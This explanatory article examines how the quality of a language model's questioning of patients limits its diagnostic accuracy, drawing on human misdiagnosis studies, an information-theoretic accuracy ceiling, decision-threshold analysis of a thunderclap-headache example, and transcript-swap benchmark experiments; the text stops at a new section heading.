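# Language models as doctors: how the quality of questioning limits diagnosis, and what this means for safety testing

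## Asking and diagnosing in a medical consultation

In a medical consultation, a doctor talks with a patient to find out what is troubling them, work out the likely cause and decide what should happen next. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now hold this kind of conversation, and some developers build them for this purpose. Like a human doctor, a language model in this role (a doctor model) has to get the relevant facts from the patient and then interpret them.

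A doctor can reason sensibly from a patient's answers and still fail to ask an important question. Suppose a woman of 45 who has had migraines for years tells her doctor that she has had a terrible headache since the morning. The doctor asks where the pain is, whether light makes it worse and whether she feels sick. Light does hurt, and she has vomited once. The doctor decides that this is another migraine and suggests painkillers, a dark room and a call in a couple of days if she is no better. The doctor never asks how quickly the pain came on, and so doesn't learn that it went from nothing to unbearable in about a minute.

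That answer would have sent her to hospital. NICE, England's guideline body, tells clinicians to establish how fast an unexplained, severe headache began and how long it took to peak. A "thunderclap" headache, which typically peaks within one to five minutes, is a warning sign of subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed over the surface of the brain, often from a burst swelling in an artery. Vomiting and dislike of light can occur with either migraine or a haemorrhage, so the doctor's questions did little to distinguish the two. Anyone outside hospital with a suspected haemorrhage should go to an emergency department immediately. Brain scans are most accurate in the first six hours, and the risk of a second bleed is highest in the first 24 hours.

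Inquiry, or history-taking, is the part of the consultation in which the doctor asks questions. Diagnosis is the step of inferring the likely condition from the facts already gathered. It usually produces a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the complaint. In this case, migraine is at the top and haemorrhage is far down or missing. The disposition is the advice on what to do next, from self-care to calling an ambulance. A red flag is a finding that points to a dangerous condition, and the doctor must ask about it even if that condition is unlikely. Haemorrhage is unlikely here, since most people with a thunderclap headache turn out not to have one. Asking the missing question would have changed the woman's disposition at once but left her diagnosis open.

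Doctors do miss these haemorrhages. *Initial misdiagnosis and outcome after subarachnoid hemorrhage* (2004) reports that 56 of 482 patients at one urban hospital had received a wrong diagnosis at their first contact with a medical professional. Mistakes matter most when patients seem only mildly ill. In *Misdiagnosis Worsens Prognosis in Subarachnoid Hemorrhage With Good Hunt and Hess Score*, a study of 236 patients with mild presentations, the odds of a poor outcome were almost four times as high after an initial misdiagnosis. Neither figure shows how many errors came from unasked questions rather than other causes. Still, the base rates make the error easy to understand. The commentary in *Worst Headache*, published by the US government's patient-safety agency on AHRQ PSNet, says that 95% of cases are self-limiting headaches. It adds that people with a long history of headaches sometimes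 develop a new and different kind.

### What a history contains

A medical history has four parts. The first is the chief complaint, the patient's own reason for coming. The second is the details of the symptoms the patient has already mentioned: when and how fast they began, where they are, what they feel like, how bad they are, and what brings them on or eases them. The third is accompanying symptoms, which the patient may not have thought worth mentioning. The last is past and family history, which covers earlier illnesses, current treatment and disease in close relatives, and usually smoking, drinking and work. Writers label the parts differently, but the content is much the same. For instance, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) call the last part the general medical and social background in *Note2Chat*, a method for training models to take histories.

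A patient's denial of a symptom can move a condition down the list of possible diagnoses. The checklists for grading a history in *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* (Thawinwisan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore include symptoms that the patient specifically denies.

The onset question in the headache case concerns a detail of a known symptom, and it is easy to skip because the patient seems to have described the symptom already. Similar omissions occur with acute aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. *A simple intervention to reduce your chance of missing an acute aortic dissection* covers 194 cases from two emergency departments, where clinicians initially missed 34 of them. The reviewers searched the notes for questions about five features of the pain, including its onset and whether it spread, and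 found all five for only 20 patients. Busy clinicians do not write down everything they ask, so the true number may be higher.

### How often the history settles the diagnosis

The classic study *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis* (Hampton, Harrison and colleagues, 1975) took place at a weekly general medical clinic in Britain. Physicians recorded the family doctor's diagnosis from the referral letter, then their own after taking the history and again after examining the patient. They could name up to three possibilities, dividing ten points of confidence among them, with "don't know" as a further option. Two months later, the researchers compared these entries with the diagnosis in the case records. The letter and history had been enough to reach that diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients. The physical examination was decisive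 in seven patients and laboratory tests in another seven.

The history left the physicians with little or no idea of the diagnosis in eight patients. Examination settled only two of those cases, and testing only one. The other five patients still had no definite physical explanation at the final review.

The figure of 66 needs careful interpretation. In 37 of the 80 patients, the final diagnosis matched the family doctor's, so the physicians got some of their diagnostic information from the referral letter, and the family doctor may well have examined the patient before writing it. The team also excluded 40 people referred for high blood pressure, which doctors find by measuring it, not by asking questions. The remaining patients had fairly non-urgent complaints, and Hampton and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings, especially emergencies. A less familiar result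 is that, after taking the history, the physicians correctly predicted how the clinic would manage the patient in only 60 cases, fewer than the 66 they had diagnosed correctly.

Internists later did a similar exercise with 80 outpatients who had new or undiagnosed conditions. The history led to the final diagnosis in 61 patients (76%). Examination and tests added fewer diagnoses, but they ruled out alternatives and raised the internists' confidence in the correct diagnosis from 7.1 to 9.3 out of 10.

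Medical teachers summarise this in a saying that a careful history will give the diagnosis 80% of the time, and *A is for aphorism* traces the saying to the 1975 paper. A similar figure appears in AI research. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024), which introduces Google's doctor model AMIE, gives a range of 60–80% for some settings. Small groups of outpatients are weak support for such broad claims, but the evidence does support a narrower one, that in non-urgent outpatient medicine most of the information that decides the diagnosis comes from what the patient says.

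### Where human doctors' questioning fails

Bad histories do show up in records of diagnostic mistakes, although such records are an imperfect source. Singh, Giardina and colleagues (2013), in *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings*, searched 212,165 visits at two American health systems for patients who had unexpectedly been hospitalized, or had come back for care, within 14 days. Physicians then read samples of those records, along with ordinary visits as controls, and confirmed 190 diagnostic errors. The reviewers found a problem with the medical history in 107 of them (56.3%). Problems with ordering further tests were about as common (57.4%), problems with the physical examination were slightly less common (47.4%), and many cases had more than one problem. In 81.1% of cases the doctor had not written down a differential diagnosis. The reviewers blamed an inaccurate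 account by the patient in only 14 cases.

The 56.3% also includes errors from poor use of what the patient did say, so in that respect it overstates the share that came from unasked questions. But the method could also understate that share. Reviewers counted an error only if the right diagnosis could have been made from information that was at hand or easily available, and a question that nobody asked tends not to show up in the notes. The reviewers also knew how each case had ended, and their agreement on what had gone wrong was moderate (a kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

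Evidence from a random sample of consultations in England points to the same conclusion. In *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues (2021) had pairs of general practitioners review 2,057 consultations from 21 practices. Working separately, at least one reviewer marked a missed diagnostic opportunity in 207 consultations, but both did so in only 35. After discussion, they agreed on 89, or 4.3% of all the consultations reviewed. The encounter between doctor and patient contributed to 61 of these, but this figure combines history, examination and the ordering of tests.

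*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (2026) analyses 52 errors on hospital wards, where the most common problem was instead in the assessment. In 40 of the errors, doctors failed to consider the right diagnosis or considered it late. One plausible reason is that ward patients arrive with a good deal of information already on file. Questioning probably matters most at the first contact, which is also where a chatbot would usually be used.

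Researchers can see which questions doctors fail to ask by sending them a trained actor who presents the same case every time. In American studies of this kind, primary care physicians obtained somewhat more than half of the information that experts thought essential, and individual scores in one group ranged from 9% to 85%. In *The impact of provider-patient communication skills on primary healthcare quality*, rural Chinese physicians covered 21.1% of the recommended questions and examinations and made an entirely wrong diagnosis in 57.5% of visits. A fair comparison for a doctor model is therefore a human doctor who also omits many questions.

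### Two kinds of test

In a complete-case test, or static test, the model receives all the facts of a case at once and names the condition. Medical examination questions work this way, typically describing a patient in a paragraph and offering four or five answers. *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis* reports a small test without multiple choice, in which ChatGPT read 30 written cases. It matched the correct diagnosis in 76.6% of them from the history alone, and in 93.3% once it had the remaining information. The first figure is close to the human ones, but ChatGPT read the histories rather than taking them itself.

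Examination-style scores therefore measure only the diagnosis step. Whoever wrote the question has already done the asking and kept only the relevant answers. An examination version of the headache case would mention that the pain peaked within a minute, so a model that would never have asked about onset could still get full marks. With a real patient, that model would have to reason without this fact, which medical knowledge can't supply.

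An interactive test makes the model ask. In the version that Zhou and colleagues use, each case has a diagnosis, a chief complaint and a set of findings that they extract from real hospital notes. The doctor model sees only the complaint. At every turn it either asks another question or stops and gives a ranked list of diagnoses. This allows two separate scores. One depends on where the true diagnosis falls in the list. The other is recall:

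recall = (relevant findings that the model elicited) ÷ (all relevant findings in the case)

A model that draws out 12 of 20 findings has a recall of 0.6, whatever it goes on to diagnose.

The cheapest way to answer a model's questions in a test consultation is to use a simulated patient, a second language model that replies from a hidden case record. Medical schools also use "simulated patient" for human role-players, so "actor" is a clearer term for them. Actors are central to the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which examiners grade a candidate's consultation with a scripted patient. Examiners can give marks for the candidate's questions as well as the conclusion.

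Tu and colleagues adapted the format to compare AMIE with 20 primary care physicians over 149 scenarios from Canada, Britain and India. The actors consulted AMIE and a physician in random order, by text chat, without knowing which was which. Specialists then graded the consultations, including the history-taking, and the actors also rated them. AMIE scored higher on most of the scales, but the physicians were not used to working by text chat, which probably hurt their performance.

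### Where models now question patients

Outside the laboratory, the most open setting is the public chatbot. A person describes a symptom, the model may or may not ask questions, and a clinician may never see the exchange. The model is responsible for questioning the person, making a diagnosis and advising what care to seek. Older symptom checkers do a similar job with fixed menus. For example, Ubie, which runs in Japan, asks users branching multiple-choice questions.

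Triage is the narrower task of sorting patients by urgency, for instance into those who need emergency care, those who can wait for an appointment and those who can look after themselves. A triage system can choose among these dispositions without a precise diagnosis, but it has to find the red flags.

In intake before a visit, a model interviews the patient and passes the result to a doctor, who can still ask about anything missing. Zhou and colleagues think this is most promising where medical staff are scarce, because it would save clinicians time. Thawinwisan and colleagues built an intake chatbot on Qwen3-14B, a small open model, and tested it on 66 primary care cases played by six actors. Three physicians checked each transcript against a list of the items in that case. The chatbot covered 72.3% of the items when it had detailed instructions and reasoned before each question, and 54.0%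 with minimal instructions and no reasoning, hardly more than Ubie's 51.1%. Coverage of family history varied most, from 98.2% in the best version to 7.1% with the same detailed instructions but no reasoning. The software ended every interview after 15 exchanges, which may have kept the chatbot from reaching topics that come late in a history.

Headache was among the complaints with the largest gains. The best version of the chatbot covered 30 percentage points more of the checklist than the other three did on average, and the researchers name thunderclap onset as one of the cues behind such gains. But the set contained only two headache cases, so the size of this gain could easily be luck.

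## What it means for questioning to limit diagnosis

A doctor model can skip several items on a history checklist without harming its diagnosis, or cover nearly all of them and miss the one answer it needed. Coverage alone therefore doesn't show how much poor questioning limited the diagnosis. That depends on what a perfect diagnostician could have concluded from the answers the model obtained.

If 100 patients give word-for-word the same answers to the same questions, and 70 have migraine while 30 have something else, the best anyone can do with the transcript is to answer "migraine" every time and be right for 70 patients. More skill does not help, because nothing in the transcript separates the 70 from the 30.

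### The accuracy ceiling

The same reasoning works for a whole clinic. Let D be the patient's condition and H the transcript, which consists of the opening complaint and every question and answer after it. Then:

best possible accuracy = Σₕ P(h) × max_d P(d | h)

Here P(h) is how often transcript h occurs, and P(d | h) is the share of patients with that transcript who have condition d. A perfect reader picks the condition with the largest share, and the sum is that reader's average accuracy over all the transcripts the questioning can produce. This is a ceiling on accuracy for anyone diagnosing from the transcript, and it depends on the questions and the patients. The same ten questions may have a high ceiling in a clinic where nearly everyone has a cold and a low one in a clinic that is sent puzzling cases.

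More reasoning cannot raise the ceiling, because of a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If a reader learns about the patient only through the transcript, nothing the reader does with the transcript can increase the information it carries about the patient's condition. A longer chain of reasoning, a textbook or a second model may bring the diagnosis closer to the ceiling. Textbooks help because they contain general facts the reader needs to estimate P(d | h), such as how often a brain bleed starts suddenly. But new facts about the patient have to come from another question, medical records, a photograph or an examination, and they then become part of H.

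In a test, a model can appear to escape the limit that questioning sets on diagnosis. Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026), in *Hx2Dx*, built an interactive test from 1,000 case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and they acknowledge that some of these cases may have been in models' training data. A model trained on a case could recognise it from a few details. Those details are enough to identify the diagnosis within the test set, so the ceiling on accuracy is high there, but real patients with the same details could have different diagnoses.

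Nobody knows the true P(d | h) for real patients, so nobody can measure the ceiling directly. Ravenda and colleagues measure a related quantity, the gathering loss, which is a model's complete-case score minus its interactive score. They treat the complete-case score as an upper bound, but it differs from the ceiling because it measures how well one particular model does with all the facts. Some of the loss may also arise because a model reads a long conversation less well than a tidy summary.

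Models can also fall well short of the ceiling. In the experiments for *MedRoundsQA* (2026), extending consultations beyond a short interview barely improved accuracy, and HuatuoGPT was the only model that gained much from the extra turns. Either the added questions revealed too little to raise the ceiling, or they raised it and the models failed to turn the new answers into a diagnosis. The researchers saw signs of both but put more weight on the second.

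### Minimum, ceiling or product

*Exploring the Inquiry-Diagnosis Relationship with Advanced Patient Simulators* (Liu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim, that inquiry and diagnosis follow Liebig's law, a rule from agricultural chemistry under which the scarcest nutrient alone determines how much a crop grows. Read strictly, this means that accuracy equals the lower of the two skills, and improving the other achieves nothing. But the paper also describes weaker and stronger models as having lower and higher ceilings, which is a looser idea. Accuracy could also be the product of the two skills.

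These interpretations imply different results when a better diagnostician reads the same transcripts. Suppose one interviewer's transcripts allow at most 50% accuracy and another's allow at most 80%. A weak diagnostician has a skill of 60% on the same scale, and a strong one has 90%.

| Reading | Poor transcripts, weak → strong diagnostician | Good transcripts, weak → strong diagnostician |
|---|---|---|
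| Strict minimum | 50% → 50% | 60% → 80% |
| Product | 30% → 45% | 48% → 72% |
| Ceiling | any values up to 50% | any values up to 80% |

Under a strict minimum, the strong diagnostician gains nothing on the poor transcripts. Under a product, accuracy rises by half in both columns. A ceiling only rules out scores above 50% and 80%, so it is compatible with either pattern below them. Only the ceiling follows from mathematics. The other two are claims about how models behave, and experiments can test them by passing one model's transcripts to another. Liu and colleagues' results already count against a strict minimum, since better diagnosticians did better on the same transcripts and better transcripts also helped the same diagnostician.

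Liebig's law is more plausible for a single patient. A correct diagnosis usually requires both a transcript that contains the deciding fact and a diagnostician who understands what it means. Across many patients, this requirement can produce either of the first two rows. Suppose the deciding fact is present in 50% of transcripts and the diagnostician could use it in 60% of cases. If the two are unrelated, they coincide in 30% of patients, which is the product. If the cases that are easy to ask about are also easy to diagnose, they can coincide in as many as 50%, which is the strict minimum. Real results probably lie between these figures, with some additional correct diagnoses from lucky guesses.

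If performance is strictly the minimum of the two skills, a developer should put all the effort into the weaker one, but if it is their product, it makes sense to improve whichever is easier.

### One question about a headache

Accuracy, the measure used so far, is a poor guide to safety. In an example with invented numbers, 50 of 1,000 patients with a headache have a brain bleed. Among those with a bleed, 80% report a sudden onset, compared with 10% of the rest. The doctor refers anyone whose risk of a bleed is at least 10%.

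If the doctor does not ask about onset, every patient has the same 5% risk and nobody is referred. If the doctor asks, 40 of the 50 patients with a bleed and 95 of the 950 without one report a sudden start. Their risk is 40 ÷ 135, or about 30%, so all 135 go to hospital. The other 865 patients stay at home. Ten of them have a bleed, a risk of about 1.2%.

Accuracy does not reflect any of this. Without the question, the most likely label for every patient is "no bleed", which is right for 950 of the 1,000. Asking the question leaves "no bleed" as the most likely label in both groups, even at a risk of 30%, so the highest possible accuracy remains 95%.

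A more refined measure is expected information gain, the average amount by which an answer reduces uncertainty about the condition. Uncertainty here means entropy, which is zero when the doctor is sure and one bit when two conditions are equally likely:

S(D | h) = −Σ_d P(d | h) × log₂ P(d | h)

The expected gain from asking question q is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer a:

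gain(q) = S(D | h) − Σₐ P(a | h, q) × S(D | h, a)

The onset question reduces entropy from about 0.29 bits to an average of 0.20, a gain of only about 0.09 bits. The most important answer, a sudden start, makes the doctor less certain. It raises entropy to 0.88 bits, because a bleed has gone from unlikely to quite possible.

To see how this could mislead, suppose that half of the 950 patients without a bleed have migraine and half have tension headache, and that sudden onset is equally rare in both groups. The doctor could instead ask whether light hurts. Suppose that 80% of the migraine patients, 20% of the tension headache patients and 50% of the patients with a bleed answer yes.

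| Question asked | Accuracy of the most likely label | Information gain | Bleeds caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | none | 0 |
| Does light hurt? | 76% | 0.26 bits | 0 |
| How fast did it start? | 47.5% | 0.09 bits | 40 |

The question about light scores much higher on accuracy and has about three times the information gain. But the risk of a bleed stays at 5% whatever the patient answers, so the question never changes who goes to hospital. A system that picks questions by expected information gain, as the medical agent in *MedClarify* (2026) does, would ask about light first unless its designers gave dangerous conditions extra weight.

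### What a question is worth

The missing ingredient is the decision that follows. Pauker and Kassirer supplied it in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which treats the probability of disease as the basis for choosing whether to treat, test or do neither. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the formula for the probability above which treatment is worthwhile:

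threshold = 1 ÷ (1 + benefit ÷ harm)

The benefit of treatment is how much it improves the outcome for a patient who has the disease, and the harm is how much it worsens the outcome for a patient who doesn't.

*Clinical decision theory* (Habbema, 1995) works through the example of a suspected clot in a leg vein. Anticoagulant drugs cut the risk of death from 10% to 2% if there is a clot, and cause a fatal bleed in 1% of patients if there is not. The benefit is 8 percentage points and the harm is 1, so the threshold for treatment is a clot probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 8), or 11.1%. By the same formula, referring at 10%, as in the headache example, means accepting up to nine needless referrals for each bleed caught.

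The value of a question is then the expected result of the best decision after hearing the answer, minus the result of the best decision without it. If p is the risk now and pₐ the risk after answer a:

value = Σₐ P(a) × max(0, pₐ × benefit − (1 − pₐ) × harm) − max(0, p × benefit − (1 − p) × harm)

The zero is the value of not referring a patient. With a benefit of 9 per caught bleed and a harm of 1 per needless referral, no patient crosses the referral threshold before the onset question, so the last term is zero. After the question, per 1,000 patients, the 40 caught bleeds add 360 units and the 95 needless referrals subtract 95. The onset question is therefore worth 265 units, compared with zero for the light question. Catching 29 bleeds with no needless referrals would be worth about 265 units too.

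Evaluators of prediction models use the same sum and call it net benefit. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* defines it as the share of patients correctly treated, minus the share needlessly treated multiplied by threshold ÷ (1 − threshold). For the onset question, that gives 0.040 − 0.095 × 1/9, or about 0.029 per patient. Evaluators still need such a measure even with better accuracy scores. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* argues this for the Brier score, a popular score for predicted probabilities.

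A question also burdens the patient, if only by taking time and patience. In *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015) subtract the harm of a test from its expected value. The same subtraction is one possible rule for when a doctor model should stop asking. In Habbema's example, the further test is an X-ray of the veins that kills 0.2% of patients. It is worth doing only if the probability of a clot is between 2.5% and 80%. Below that range the patient should go without treatment, and above it treatment should start at once. Similarly, with a referral threshold of 10%, and ignoring the burden of asking, the onset question can change the decision only for patients whose risk beforehand is between about 1.4% and 33%.

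The invented 80% is not far from the figure in *Updates on aneurysmal subarachnoid hemorrhage*, which reports a sudden headache in about 70% of patients whose bleed came from a burst aneurysm. *Management of patients presenting to the emergency department* (Walton, Hodgson and colleagues, 2022) found that on average 5.0% of patients had a haemorrhage in studies of one decision rule. Those patients had come to hospital with a severe headache that peaked within an hour, so someone had already established the onset. A much larger share of a chatbot's users would have ordinary headaches.

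A lower base rate changes the result. *Spontaneous Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Carpenter, Hussain and colleagues, 2016) puts haemorrhage at roughly 1% of acute headaches. With 10 bleeds among 1,000 patients and the other invented figures unchanged, a sudden start raises the risk to only 7.5%. A doctor who refers at 10% would send nobody to hospital, so the question would be worthless. A doctor who refers at 5%, judging a miss to be 19 times as bad as a needless referral, would catch eight of the 10 bleeds by asking the same question.

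The choice of threshold is therefore a judgement about harm, which more medical knowledge will not settle. NICE's *Symptoms and signs*, the evidence review behind its advice on these bleeds, notes that a missed haemorrhage can be disastrous, but that investigating everyone with a headache exposes some people to unnecessary risk and may not be cost-effective. The Ottawa rule, a six-item checklist for emergency departments, strongly favours caution. Walton and colleagues estimate that it detects 99.5% of haemorrhages but also flags 76% of patients without one. If it performed equally well on the first 1,000 invented patients, it would catch practically all 50 bleeds and send about 720 other patients for investigation. It would be better than the onset question alone only if a missed bleed were more than 60 times as bad as a needless investigation.

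The example also reduces the answer to "sudden" or "not sudden". Patients may say the onset took seconds, ten minutes or most of the morning, and each answer implies a different risk. *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* (Mungan) shows that threshold models recommend too little testing when they reduce graded results to yes or no. The same simplification could make a question look less useful than it is.

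### Hard cases

Some complaints leave little to ask about the cause. A woman who has had several bladder infections and recognises the burning is probably right about what it is, so P(d | h) is close to 1 before the first question and the ceiling can barely rise. Questioning can still limit her treatment, because the choice of antibiotic depends on whether she is pregnant, which reveals almost nothing about which condition she has. Ravenda and colleagues saw a milder version of the opening complaint leaving less to ask. Their models did best in obstetrics and gynaecology, at 58.0% on average, perhaps because the opening line already gave the patient's sex and any pregnancy, but the group had only 17 cases.

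*AIPatient Arena* (2026), which scores whole consultations, also found different results for diagnosis and treatment. When the researchers kept only the consultations that had elicited enough information, every model's diagnosis score rose, by 0.15 to 0.28 points, but the medication safety scores hardly changed. The models may have known too little about the drugs, or the facts needed to prescribe safely may differ from those needed to identify the disease.

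A model can also score well by guessing from base rates. Among the first 1,000 invented headache patients, a model that asks nothing and answers "no bleed" is right 95% of the time. If a brain scan would make it right every time, its gathering loss is only five percentage points, yet it misses all 50 bleeds. An evaluator should therefore compare a model with the best guess from the complaint alone and count the dangerous conditions separately. Difficult test cases hide how well guessing works. Ravenda and colleagues used journal reports that favour uncommon conditions, so guessing the common one scores poorly there, though it may do very well in a general clinic.

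A patient may not know the answer to a question. *MTDiag* (2026) notes that patients routinely make errors of comprehension, recall and expression when they report their history. Some cannot report it at all. In *Symptoms presented during emergency telephone calls for patients with spontaneous subarachnoid haemorrhage*, a study of 224 patients in Copenhagen, callers described persisting unconsciousness in 14.7% of cases. They mentioned headache in only 58.9% and neck pain in 32.6%, although the dispatcher may not have asked about these symptoms in some calls.

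A patient's "I don't know" belongs in the transcript, but it may leave the estimated risk unchanged. If a quarter of the 1,000 patients, both with and without a bleed, cannot say how their headache began, the onset question catches 30 bleeds instead of 40. The questioning is not at fault for this loss, so a fair assessment compares the model's transcript with the best one that the patient, or someone with her, could have provided.

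By that standard, the model's questioning can still be at fault when the patient knows the answer but describes it badly. In one *MedRoundsQA* case, a patient with limited language skills talked about eating too much salt, and the model settled on general stomach complaints. When a more articulate version of the same patient stressed rapid weight gain and swelling, the model asked about breathlessness when lying down, a sign of heart failure. The first patient could presumably have answered that question too.

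Finally, some facts can be found only by examining the patient, not by asking questions. Carpenter and colleagues express the strength of a finding as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the finding is in patients with the disease than in those without. For haemorrhage, the ratio is 4.1 for neck pain, which a patient can report, and 6.6 for a stiff neck, which an examiner has to find. If the initial risk is 5%, neck pain raises it to about 18% and a stiff neck raises it to about 26%. These were the two strongest individual findings in the review, and neither was enough to confirm or exclude a bleed. The invented onset question has a higher ratio than either, at 8. One likely reason is that doctors had already selected the real patients on suspicion of a bleed, often because of a sudden start.

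A doctor model that works only by text therefore has a ceiling below 100%, however well it asks questions. Ravenda and colleagues let their models request examinations and tests as well as question the patient, so their gathering loss includes failures to order the right test. Average accuracy was lowest in lung medicine (26.9%), where the deciding evidence is often in a scan or breathing test. It was also low in dermatology (31.6%), where someone usually has to look at the skin. A text-only model in these fields should be judged partly on whether it recognises when a patient needs an examination and refers them for one. In the headache case, neck pain alone would raise the risk above the 10% threshold, and an early scan could then almost settle the diagnosis.

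## Experiments that separate questioning from diagnosis

When a doctor model questions a patient and then names the wrong condition, its score doesn't show which step went wrong. Researchers can find out by having one model ask the questions and another read the transcript and give the diagnosis. Differences in score come from the diagnosis step when several models read the same transcripts, and from the questioning when one model reads transcripts from several questioners.

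### Three questioners and five diagnosticians

Liu and colleagues, at the Chinese AI company Baichuan and Renmin University, based their claim that diagnosis follows Liebig's law on an experiment of this kind. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each questioned a simulated patient for one to five rounds. The researchers thought patients would accept about five rounds at most. Those three models and two OpenAI models with stronger reasoning, o1-mini and o1-preview, then each made diagnoses from all the transcripts.

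From the five-round transcripts, o1-preview correctly diagnosed 43.9% of cases when Claude had asked the questions, 48.1% when GPT-4o had and 50.0% when GPT-4o-mini had. Claude's transcripts generally led to the lowest accuracy, whichever model made the diagnosis. With every questioner's transcripts, o1-preview was the most accurate diagnostician and GPT-4o-mini the least. Because GPT-4o-mini questioned well but diagnosed poorly, the researchers suggested using a separate model for each step.

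The gaps between questioners are small. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Averaging several runs reduces the effect of randomness in the models' answers, but not the effect of which cases happen to be in the set. With 200 cases, for example, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the 1.9-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could easily be chance. Claude's repeated last place is better evidence of a real difference, but all five diagnosticians read the same Claude transcripts, so their results are not independent.

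Liu and colleagues then tried to explain why some questions worked better. They had GPT-4o sort every question into one of four types, matching the four parts of a history. Nearly all consultations opened with the chief complaint. GPT-4o-mini and Claude sometimes opened by asking about a list of possible symptoms instead, such as fever or cough, which got in the way of the patient's own account. That may be why GPT-4o's transcripts were the best after a single round. In later rounds Claude used far more of its questions to ask for details of known symptoms, which left fewer for everything else. GPT-4o-mini usually asked more about past and family history than GPT-4o did, and this seemed to help from the third round when o1-preview was the reader.

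This is a reasonable guess about the cause, but three questioners are too few to establish it. They differ in many ways besides their mix of questions, and nobody tested whether a different mix would improve Claude's transcripts. The question types are also so broad that the one Claude supposedly overused includes the question about onset that the doctor failed to ask the woman with the headache. In addition, the simulated patient learned only from Chinese dialogues, which the researchers warn limits how well it performs in English.

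### A thousand journal cases

Ravenda and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with their Hx2Dx test, which uses 1,000 journal cases from 1992 to 2026. The doctor model starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and reason for the visit. At each turn it can ask the patient a question, request an examination or test, or end the consultation with a diagnosis. After 50 turns it must give a diagnosis. The simulated patient answers only what the doctor model asks. A separate agent holds the examination and test results from the original case report, and it either returns the requested result unchanged or replies that it is unavailable.

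In the complete-case version, the same doctor model receives the opening sentence, the patient's whole script and every result, including the images, all at once. A grader marks the diagnosis as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and the main accuracy figure counts both correct and partly correct diagnoses as successes. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite plays the patient, looks up the results and grades the diagnoses. It is also one of the seven models tested, although it came only fourth in the interactive version.

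All seven models scored lower when they had to gather the facts themselves, by between 24.8 and 36.5 percentage points. With 1,000 cases, the margin of error on each score is about three points either way, so these losses are far too large to be chance. GPT-6 Luna ranked first on complete cases but third in the interactive version, so a hospital that chose a model by its complete-case score would not have chosen the best one for interactive diagnosis.

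The researchers then removed the final diagnoses from the transcripts of the best interactive model, GLM 5.3 Flash. They gave each transcript to the other six models as if those models had conducted the consultation, and asked for a diagnosis. The last column of the table is the rise in accuracy with GLM's transcripts, divided by the gathering loss.

| Model | Complete case | Own questioning | GLM's transcripts | Gathering loss (points) | Share of loss recovered |
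|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% | 36.5 | 24% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | – | 25.3 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% | 24.8 | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% | 36.2 | 38% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% | 34.3 | 71% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 45.9% | 34.2 | 70% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 44.9% | 29.4 | 65% |

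Llama 4 Scout's accuracy doubled when it diagnosed from transcripts of GLM's questioning instead of its own. It was 30.8 points behind GLM when each model asked its own questions, but only 6.4 points behind when both diagnosed from GLM's transcripts, so the change of transcript removed about four-fifths of the gap between these two models.

Ravenda and colleagues conclude that weaker models fail in interactive tests mainly because they don't obtain the evidence. The swap supports this for Llama, Ministral and Gemma, but the conclusion is less secure for the stronger models. DeepSeek had little to gain because its own questioning was nearly as good as GLM's. GPT-6 Luna improved by 8.9 points, to a score statistically level with GLM's own, but still scored 27.6 points lower than it did on complete cases. The researchers favour the explanation that GLM missed facts a better interviewer would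 have found, but the swap can't rule out other causes for the remaining gap.

### What else the transcripts passed on

A transcript contains more than the patient's answers. When a test result included an image, GLM's written description of it stayed in the transcript, so a model that is bad at reading scans got some of GLM's interpretation along with the evidence. GLM's choice of questions also hints at the diagnosis. A doctor who asks whether a headache peaked within a minute is clearly worried about a bleed, and a reader can tell this before seeing the answer. These hints remain after the final diagnosis is removed. Both effects would make missing facts seem to explain more of the weaker models' gains than they did.

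The swap also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from talking to the patient. GLM ordered many more tests than any other model, so its advantage might come more from the scans and blood results than from its history-taking. A public chatbot usually has only the conversation, so a developer can't assume that it would lose the same 25 to 37 points, or that better questions would recover them. The experiment would have been more relevant to these chatbots if it had passed on GLM's exchanges with the patient without the test results.

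Asking more questions was not enough to ensure a correct diagnosis. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma both used nearly all of their 50 turns, but their accuracies differed by almost 22 points. Gemini and Llama both stopped after about 20 to 25 turns, and their accuracies differed by 15 points. Within each model, consultations that ended in a wrong diagnosis were no shorter than successful ones, and for most models they were slightly longer. Hard cases probably take longer and go wrong more often, so this doesn't mean that extra questions do harm.

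In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) had 32 models request clinical information, one item at a time, on 20 difficult blood cancer cases. The models that obtained a larger share of the available information had higher overall accuracy, with a correlation of 0.69. Obtaining more information is different from taking more turns, though, since only 58.8% of requests produced anything. Many were invalid or asked for results that were not available yet. The correlation is also hard to interpret. A model that knows more about leukaemia will probably request better tests and understand the results better, so the two would rise together even if only one of them affected accuracy. Swapping transcripts avoids this problem, but Braitsch and colleagues did not do that.

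### Whether the complete-case score is a fair target

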